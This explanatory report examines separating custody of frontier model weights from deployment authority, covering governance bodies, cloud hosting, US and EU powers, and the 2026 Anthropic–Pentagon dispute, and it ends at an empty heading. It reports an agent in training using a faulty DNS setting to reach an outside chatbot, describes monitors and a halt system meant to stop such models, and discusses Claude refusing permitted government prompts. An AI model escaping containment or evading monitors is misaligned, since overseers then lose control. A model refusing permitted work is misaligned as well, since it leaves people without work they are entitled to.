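# Separating custody of frontier model weights from the authority to deploy them

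## What are custody and deployment authority, and why separate them?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Its developer usually both stores the trained model on computers it controls and decides who may use it and for what. Custody is physical or technical possession of an asset, with the duty to keep it safe. Deployment authority is the recognized right to decide whether, for whom and on what terms a model runs. Separating them means giving custody to one party, the custodian, and the right to approve deployment to another, the authorizer, so that the custodian cannot deploy the model alone and the authorizer cannot take it.

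### Weights and copying

The custodian holds a model's weights, which are a very large file of numbers. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, describes them as the numerical parameters that determine the model's output for a given input, such as a user's question. The developer sets their values by training the model on an enormous number of examples. After training, anyone with a readable copy of the weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

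Running a frontier model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). They would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, but Moonshot stores them in a 4-bit format, and the download is 1.56 terabytes. For each token (a word or part of one), the model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or sub-networks, so only about 104 billion parameters are active. The next token may need different experts, though, so an operator normally keeps all of them in fast memory. Eight graphics processors with 192 gigabytes each hold 1.54 terabytes in total, slightly less than the download, and Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, advises against trying to run Kimi K3 on such a machine. A company, a large university or a government could obtain enough hardware to run the model, but a hobbyist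 could not.

Copying a model's weights takes only storage and a connection, far less than running the model requires. A thief who copies them leaves the originals in place and the developer's service running as before, so the developer may never notice. The developer also cannot recall the copy. NTIA points out that people who have downloaded a model can keep sharing it after a platform takes it down. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

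### Seven powers

"Custody" and "authority" are too coarse to use in a design. Together they cover seven powers: holding the weights, copying them, running them, modifying them, approving a use, forbidding a use, and inspecting. Modifying includes fine-tuning, which is a short further round of training on new data. Fine-tuning costs much less than training a model from scratch, and NTIA warns that it can remove a model's safeguards. Inspecting can mean examining the model itself or the record of what people did with it.

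The abilities to hold, copy, run and modify model weights usually come together, because anyone with a readable file and the necessary hardware can do all four, whatever the contract allows. Encryption might separate them, which is why so much of the technical work concerns it. By contrast, the powers to approve, forbid and inspect exist only where a law, a contract or a mechanism creates them.

*Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) covers the same subject from the user's side, classifying access by which group gets it, what style it takes and which part of the model it reaches. The styles include sampling (sending inputs and reading outputs), inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying. Approving and forbidding belong one level above these styles because they are powers over someone else's access.

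An authorizer with a veto can stop a use of a model but cannot order one. A power of command is much larger, because it lets the authorizer order a use even if the custodian objects. Suppose a custodian holds a model, a public body must approve each new use, and a ministry wants the model for military planning. If the public body has only a veto, the ministry can use the model only when both the public body and the custodian agree. If the public body can command, the custodian must comply once the public body approves. People arguing about government control of AI often treat these two powers as one, though someone could sensibly favor a veto and still fear a power of command.

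A veto also has to last beyond the first approval. An authorizer who approves delivery of a readable copy of the weights, and cannot stop its use a week later, no longer has a veto.

### Segregation of duties

Accountants have long handled a lower-stakes version of this problem through segregation of duties. The University of Louisville's staff policy *Segregation of Duties* (2015) defines this as separating the custodial, record-keeping and authorization functions of a business process so that no employee can complete a whole transaction alone.

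An office keeps $5,000 in a cash box. A clerk holds the box, and a manager signs a slip for each payment. A bookkeeper, who doesn't handle payments, records the slips and counts the cash once a month. In March the manager signs slips for $1,200, and the clerk pays them and pockets another $400. The box should hold $3,800, but the bookkeeper counts $3,400, so the clerk has to account for the missing $400.

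If the clerk can also sign slips, the clerk can make one out for $400 to a supplier who does not exist and take the money. The slips then total $1,600, the box holds $3,400, and the books still balance. This is why the clerk who holds the cash may not approve payments. Letting the clerk keep the books would also make it possible to hide a theft, so the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (2008) bars employees with custody of cash from maintaining or reconciling the related accounts.

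*Federal Internal Control Standards*, a manual from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), sets out the same three-way split of authority, custody and accounting for US federal managers. GAO values the split partly because it makes it harder for managers to bypass controls, which is known as "management override". It acknowledges that the split can't rule out override, because two employees can collude. Where an office has too few people to divide the work, GAO tells managers to use another control.

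For a model, the custodian takes the clerk's role, the authorizer takes the manager's, and a third party records every run and every copy. The monthly count does not carry over. It works for cash because stolen cash is missing from the box, but someone who steals weights by copying them leaves all 2.8 trillion in place. The record-keeper therefore has to log access as it happens. Even a perfect log only records a loss that nobody can reverse, so GAO's advice to consider controls that prevent a bad event before controls that detect one should be close to absolute for weights.

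### Where the powers lie in four arrangements

Who has which power depends mostly on where the weights are stored. The table shows who usually holds each power when no technical lock keeps the people who operate the machines from accessing the weights.

| Power | Developer alone serves the model | Cloud company hosts it | Customer runs it on an isolated network | Developer publishes the weights |
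|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Developer | Developer and cloud company | Developer and customer | Anyone who downloads them |
| Copy | Developer | Both, though a contract limits the cloud company | Both, though a contract limits the customer | Anyone |
| Run | Developer | Both | Both | Anyone with the hardware |
| Modify | Developer | Both in practice, developer by right | Both in practice, as the contract allows by right | Anyone |
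| Approve a use | Developer | Developer sets terms, cloud company admits customers | Developer before delivery, customer afterwards | Nobody's approval is necessary |
| Forbid a use | Developer, at once | Cloud company at once, developer through the contract | Customer at once, developer through the contract | Developer, through a license |
| Inspect use | Developer | Cloud company, within its privacy rules | Customer | Each user, for that user's own copy |

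When a developer alone serves a model, it holds both custody of the weights and the authority to deploy them. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, describes this arrangement in *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on his site dri.es: the provider keeps the weights private, controls how customers reach the model and decides when to update it. Outsiders can send questions and read answers.

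Cloud hosting already gives a working copy of a model to a company other than its developer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that its Bedrock service keeps each developer's models in a dedicated account inside AWS, and that the developers cannot enter these accounts. This is meant to keep customers' data from the developers, but it also prevents them from checking for themselves how people use their models there. Custody and authority are thus partly separate, but the separation depends mostly on the contract, because a host that can run a model for approved customers has the equipment to run it for others.

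The developer's position is even weaker on an isolated network, which has no outside connection. A contract may ban certain uses, but the developer cannot detect a breach or switch the model off remotely. Chipmakers offer designs meant to restore some control. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes one in which a separate authority releases the key that decrypts the weights.

Moonshot AI moved Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, from hosted access to open weights in about two weeks. In October 2026, in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company offered the model through its own services and promised the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day, along with Huawei's announcement that its own chips could run the model. Until the release, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model from everyone,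 but afterwards it had to rely on a license, and NTIA observes that license terms of this kind can be hard to enforce. Bengio and Hadfield-Menell argue that people can modify open-weight models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. Large models call for a small qualification because NTIA notes that they are more likely to run in commercial data centers, so a legal demand can at least be sent to the operator.

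No authorizer can be added to a model after publication. Separation is a question about weights that are still private.

### The case for separation

The argument rests on several premises, and they are not equally secure.

The case for separation starts from the claim that running a frontier model can do grave harm or give its user great power over others. Anyone who rejects this claim has little reason to accept the burdens of separation. Buytaert, who favors open weights, wrote in July 2026 that he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that makes mass-casualty harm much easier, but that he thought such a model was only a matter of time.

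A party with both custody of a model's weights and the authority to deploy it, such as a company's leadership or an engineer with unusually wide access, can misuse the model without anyone's help. The misuse can happen through internal deployment, where a developer's own staff and systems use the model. This doesn't require releasing a product, and it can go on without any outsider knowing that the model exists.

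When one party holds the weights and also decides how they are deployed, a government, major investor or blackmailer who wants the model put to some use has to pressure only that party. Adding a separate authorizer means they have to pressure both, provided that the authorizer can only veto deployment. If it could also order deployment, pressuring the authorizer alone would be enough.

Finally, a thief who robs a party holding both the weights and the authority to deploy them gets everything needed to run the model. The research institute RAND warns in *Securing the AI Lifecycle* that theft of weights can lead to replication of the model, and anyone with a readable copy can run it without permission. This risk supports separation less than people tend to suppose, because moving the right of approval to a public body doesn't stop a thief if the custodian's copy is still readable. A formal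 separation restrains people who expect to answer for breaking a rule, but protecting against theft requires the custodian's copy to be useless by itself.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much a split reduces risk when it really binds both parties. Suppose each party has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, whether through its own misconduct, pressure or burglary. If one party holds both powers, the risk is 5%. If two parties hold one power each and fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, a twentieth of the single-party risk. But if one party's failure is accompanied by the other's half the time, because the same government pressures both or the same software flaw lets intruders into both, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is still half the single-party risk.

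Separation also blocks more good uses. If each party independently blocks 5% of good uses by mistake, together they block 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Separation makes sense where a wrong use does much more harm than a wrong refusal and the two parties are actually independent, which two subsidiaries of one company would not be.

### The developer's objection

Developers can object that they built and tested the model, know its weaknesses better than any outsider, and will be sued if it causes harm. An outside authorizer might risk nothing. Dividing control can also make it harder to say who is responsible for a given harm. Buytaert makes this point about open weights, where one organization trains a model, another distributes it and a third builds the product.

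The point about liability is the weaker half. Courts impose liability only after the harm, and a company can pay no more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against the disasters that motivate separation. Even before any harm, Kembery and colleagues argue, companies may lack reason to govern access responsibly when doing so conflicts with their duties to shareholders. Buytaert's own principle, that responsibility should go to whoever controlled the relevant choice, offers a remedy for the blurring of blame. Under that principle, the authorizer is responsible for its approvals and the custodian for securing the weights.

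The point about knowledge is harder to dismiss. Under a veto, the developer still uses its expertise to test the model and propose what to do with it, and an outsider may catch what insiders miss. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) suggest in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study that Google supported, that the pace and commercial pressure of frontier development can leave well-meaning developers with blind spots. But an authorizer who sees only what the developer chooses to show adds delay without providing an independent check.

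To judge independently, the authorizer must be able to inspect the model. Hurel and colleagues grade this access by depth. Black-box access allows sending queries and reading outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. They list model theft first among the security risks of such access. An authorizer that demanded its own white-box copy would know enough to decide well, but it would also become a second custodian.

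## Who holds frontier model weights today, and who decides on their use?

Some leading models already have several custodians.

### The developers' own copies

The developer keeps the first copy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, commits it to encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit, keeping detailed access logs and requiring more than one person to approve access. This segregates duties within one company. An engineer who wants the weights needs a colleague's consent, but every approver works for OpenAI, so the rule does not restrain the company itself. The encryption also does not protect the weights while the model is running, because an ordinary processor needs them in readable form.

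Google is the simplest case. It develops the Gemini models, designs its own AI chips and owns the data centers, so it needs no outside host.

### The cloud companies

OpenAI's terms with Microsoft go well beyond hosting. Under an agreement the companies signed in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (Microsoft, 2025). These include models OpenAI builds after it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work. Microsoft's rights to "research IP" end sooner, in 2030 or when an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. Research IP covers OpenAI's confidential development methods and any models meant only for research or internal deployment. It doesn't include the weights of other models or the code for running and fine-tuning them, so Microsoft keeps its rights to those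 after its research IP rights end.

Microsoft has a right to what it needs to run and modify the models that OpenAI releases. An amendment in April 2026 left this right in place. Microsoft (2026) announced that its license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI may now serve all its products on any cloud. More companies can therefore host OpenAI's models.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to clear major releases, but Microsoft had a working OpenAI model and could run it before the board reviewed it. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run a small test without prior review.

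Anthropic has sold its Claude models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft since November 2025, and custody of the weights can differ among them. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the working copy of the weights is in an account that Anthropic cannot enter. Google offers Claude as a managed service in its own cloud and also supplies Anthropic with chips, so Google's machines hold the weights in memory. When Claude launched in preview on Microsoft's Foundry service, the models ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's documentation, and Microsoft supplied access and billing. Customers would hardly notice the difference, but a cloud company that only forwards requests to Anthropic has no working copy of the weights to misuse.

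Adding hosts that can each run a model alone works against separation, because misuse then requires only one party to fail, not two. Suppose, for illustration, that each party has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If a developer and two hosts can each run the model alone, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, nearly three times the risk with the developer alone.

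### Government machines

Some copies of the weights are on government-controlled computers. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in January 2025 that OpenAI would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer the laboratory uses for national security research. The laboratory controls the building, power and network, so OpenAI has a say over the model's use only through its agreement with the laboratory. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over which uses such agreements may prohibit.

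Demand from security agencies is growing. In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum directing these agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Who holds the weights will depend on whether agencies use the models through a remote connection, which leaves the weights with the developer or its host, or through copies on their own networks.

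### Who signs off a release

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives oversight of these decisions to a Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the model against it, and decided what safeguards a release required.

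When Delaware's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the company accepted that the committee could require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. To use this veto, the committee needs the company's staff to tell it about problems in time and then to obey it.

It is reasonable to worry that a company's staff may not obey its board. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make the people who ran the company's systems accept the decision.

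Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model that might cross a danger threshold. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they did not need the consent of either.

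The trust's main power is over who sits on the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, but its stock carries no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. On those matters, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single share. Anthropic also has a class of non-voting stock, held mainly by strategic business partners, so a host gains no say over the board by investing in it.

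Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can stop company decisions. It would most obviously do so through the directors it elects, but in October 2026 they lacked a majority because one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the chief executive could break a tie. If the three trust-elected directors had opposed a release and the other three, including the chief executive, had favored it, the chief executive would have decided.

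Even with every seat filled, the trust has limits. One of its four directors is a "designated" director. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic上市在即*, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this seat, or its removal of the director without cause, and send the matter to an employee vote. The blogger Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The second judgment seems to describe the trust's tools correctly, because replacing directors can change the company's course over months, while the company can release a model in a day.

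Google DeepMind has no counterpart to the Foundation's committee or the trust. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a critical capability level needed a safety case, a structured argument that its risks were acceptable, before general release. Google's own governance bodies decided whether the argument was good enough.

### OpenAI's three stages and the 35-second halt

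Most of these procedures focus on public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) sets out rules that begin much earlier. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and use by outsiders. Before moving from one stage to the next, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards.

The article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes OpenAI's safeguards at three stages, from research to public release. During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access and relies on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust their alignment (their tendency to behave as intended) to prevent harm. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI treats this as a major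 change in risk, and before allowing it, tests the model's alignment and how easily it can be monitored. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and brings in outside testers for the most capable models.

The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and the Foundation's committee oversees the process. Because the word is "may", a model could reach OpenAI's staff without the group having examined it. OpenAI wants formal review to begin earlier, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an aspiration for now.

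The halt is the most concrete part. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model and can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The mechanism, as 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), explains it, is simple:

1. Monitoring models check what a model under training is reasoning and doing. When they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room.
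2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the software stores recent permissions for a short time.
4. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until it is working again.

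The 35 seconds start only when a person or monitoring system orders a stop, which can take hours. On September 20, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours, then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated. A faster switch would have saved little time without a faster decision to use it.

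Control Room's design matters more for separation than its speed. Once someone else withdraws permission, a researcher cannot get output from the model, even with a job set up and machines ready. This in practice separates operating a model from authorizing its use, although both sides belong to OpenAI. However, it covers only research jobs, and OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown arrangements. The check is also in OpenAI's own software, so anyone who ran a readable copy of the weights with different software could bypass it.

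### What the US government can do

The US government's formal role is mostly an opportunity to examine models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, tells agencies to build a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

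The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, which would help defend critical infrastructure. The access period therefore comes before a limited release, which may happen well before the public one. The order leaves the form of access open, so a developer could offer a private connection and keep the weights. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, but not whether the developer may release it.

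Under section 3(c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. Agencies therefore can't cite that section as authority to require one, but the clause doesn't ban licensing or take away their powers under other laws. In the same month, the government used one such power, export controls, to make Anthropic suspend access to a model.

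The Congressional Research Service noted that under a voluntary scheme, major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would make those systems a target. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology test major models before and after release, but those agreements left out some frontier developers and did not require public reports.

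On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the Trump administration's AI framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework was unclassified but the White House would not publish it, and that its benchmarks and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

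That exemption has some logic, because open models were behind the best closed ones. But it covers the one kind of release that nobody can undo, and it becomes harder to defend as open models improve.

By mid-October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system and listed basic questions that remained open, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The label overstates the framework's legal force, since the order sets no penalty for a developer who declines, but it partly describes the incentives. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its model exceeds it, so the safe course is to submit every strong model. The developer also knows that the government can restrict access by other means and is a large potential customer. A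 government request can therefore work much like a requirement, but without published criteria or a formal decision that a developer could challenge.

Congress could replace this with a statute. In July the Congressional Research Service pointed to two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft, covers transparency and security testing. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act already requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but they don't need the state's approval to release a model.

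### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has more formal power. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these fines.

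The Commission can use this veto only after a model is released. A developer does not need its permission to put a model on the European market, although one that has signed the EU's code of practice must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks. The veto also covers only Europe, so a developer that withdraws a model there can keep selling it elsewhere. Use inside a company is even harder to regulate, because the Act's duties mostly apply to models that a provider places on the market. OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has deployed externally. It applies the framework to internal use only in some cases, to address the risk that a model will circumvent oversight.

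For EU purposes, OpenAI assigns oversight of these risks to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. A company in the same group can be held legally responsible, but it is unlikely to exercise much independent judgment.

### Half a separation

Most of the bodies that authorize the use of frontier models today cannot take a model and use it themselves. Neither the Foundation's committee nor Anthropic's trust has a copy of the weights that it could run, and the European Commission would have to obtain one from a developer. The US government is the exception wherever it has a model on its own machines.

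But in every case the custodian can still deploy the model alone. If OpenAI's leaders kept using a model internally after the Foundation's committee forbade it, they would break a commitment and might face a lawsuit, but their computers would still run the model. The same is true of a cloud company that ignores its contract. Control Room comes closest to a technical barrier, but the company it would need to restrain also operates it.

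## What happened when the US government and Anthropic disagreed over deployment in 2026?

The US government and Anthropic disagreed twice in 2026 over who could use a Claude model and for what. Each time, one party could run the model and the other claimed the right to forbid a use. In the first dispute, the Pentagon was running Claude on classified networks, and Anthropic's contract terms ruled out two uses. In the second, Anthropic had the weights, and the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off every foreign user.

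### Two forbidden uses

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Anthropic's partners' platforms to access Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the lawsuits that followed, described the arrangement in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic protects commercial Claude by training the model to behave well, running software that detects harmful requests and can sometimes intervene, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov had only a weak form of the detection software, which recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not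 see the scores. The remaining protections were the training, which Anthropic finished before delivery, and the usage policy, which Lin called "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not technically enforce the policy or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

The Pentagon's version of the policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted both bans until the fall of 2025. When the two sides began discussing Claude's use on a new platform, GenAI.mil, that fall, the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

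Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, though he allowed that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defense. On surveillance, he objected that the law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these records into a picture of any person's life. A contract that permits every lawful use would therefore permit this kind of surveillance.

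The government argued that the law already limits the armed forces, and that choices within the law belong to officials who answer to the voters. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it. This argument is serious because commanders can't easily plan around a supplier's private view of what counts as "mass" surveillance or an "autonomous" weapon. If every supplier wrote its own exceptions, the military would work under differing company policies that no voter chose.

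### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26 and offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider. He also pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while treating Claude as essential to it.

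On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations and barred every military contractor from doing any business with the company.

A supply-chain-risk designation is a procurement power that Congress created so officials could exclude suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage government systems or spy through them. Hegseth made formal determinations under two such laws on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That same morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon canceled the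 $200 million contract, and OpenAI made a deal to supply the military instead, Newsday reported.

### The "operational veto"

Michael argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" over the military by writing unreasonably restrictive terms into its contracts. He warned that the company could disable Claude or secretly alter it during a war.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes sworn evidence in reply that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to change or stop a running model. A deployed model's weights stay as they were on delivery, and Anthropic cannot push changes to the model without the Pentagon's knowledge and approval. Engineers with security clearances can work on a deployed copy only with the Pentagon's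 permission and under its supervision. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it. Anthropic had also proposed contract language disclaiming any operational veto.

Anthropic won on these technical facts. Lin found that the government had not rebutted its evidence, and by August the government had backed away from the claim about a back door. Anthropic had a contractual right to forbid two uses but no way to stop either. If it had somehow learned of a breach, its remedy would have been to sue the military.

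The government's better arguments, one of which is about delay, don't depend on a kill switch. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic denies having sought any approval role in operations. If Michael's account is right, though, a commander who meant to honor the contract might have had to wait for Anthropic's approval. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, supported the government in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it argues that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

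Another argument is that a custodian may control the weights, but the developer has already shaped the model's behavior through training, so the model can refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that commercial Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice. But testing may not reveal every refusal in advance, and a refusal during a battle could lead to deaths.

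The Pentagon will also want newer models, since a static copy falls behind within months, and the developer decides how to train them. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas pressed Anthropic on this at the appeals hearing in May, suggesting that it might not matter whether the court considered the model then in use or a later one.

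These worries are reasonable, but they are poor grounds for the designation. The government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so hidden refusals and unwelcome updates are a risk with every supplier. The contract term Hegseth demanded would not have removed these risks. As Anthropic argued, a company that meant to sabotage the military would have signed the contract and kept quiet.

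### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. Judge Lin in San Francisco provisionally blocked his actions on March 26 and ruled against them on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the law before her, which covers an "adversary" subverting a system. She noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers, which Anthropic had never disputed.

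The D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial loss to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict.

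On September 25 the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the department "had ample support" for finding a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). His opinion emphasized the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This concern is about training, and it remains even though the claim about a kill switch failed. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing.

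The courts applied different statutes, so their rulings on the two designations can both stand. But Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and the appeals court's majority rejected that claim.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that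 contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

The Pentagon moved away from Anthropic's products while the litigation was still under way. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on September 11 that the migration was nearly complete, and the department said that month that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Winning on rehearing would make Anthropic eligible for contracts again but would not oblige the Pentagon to award it any.

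### How much the terms were worth

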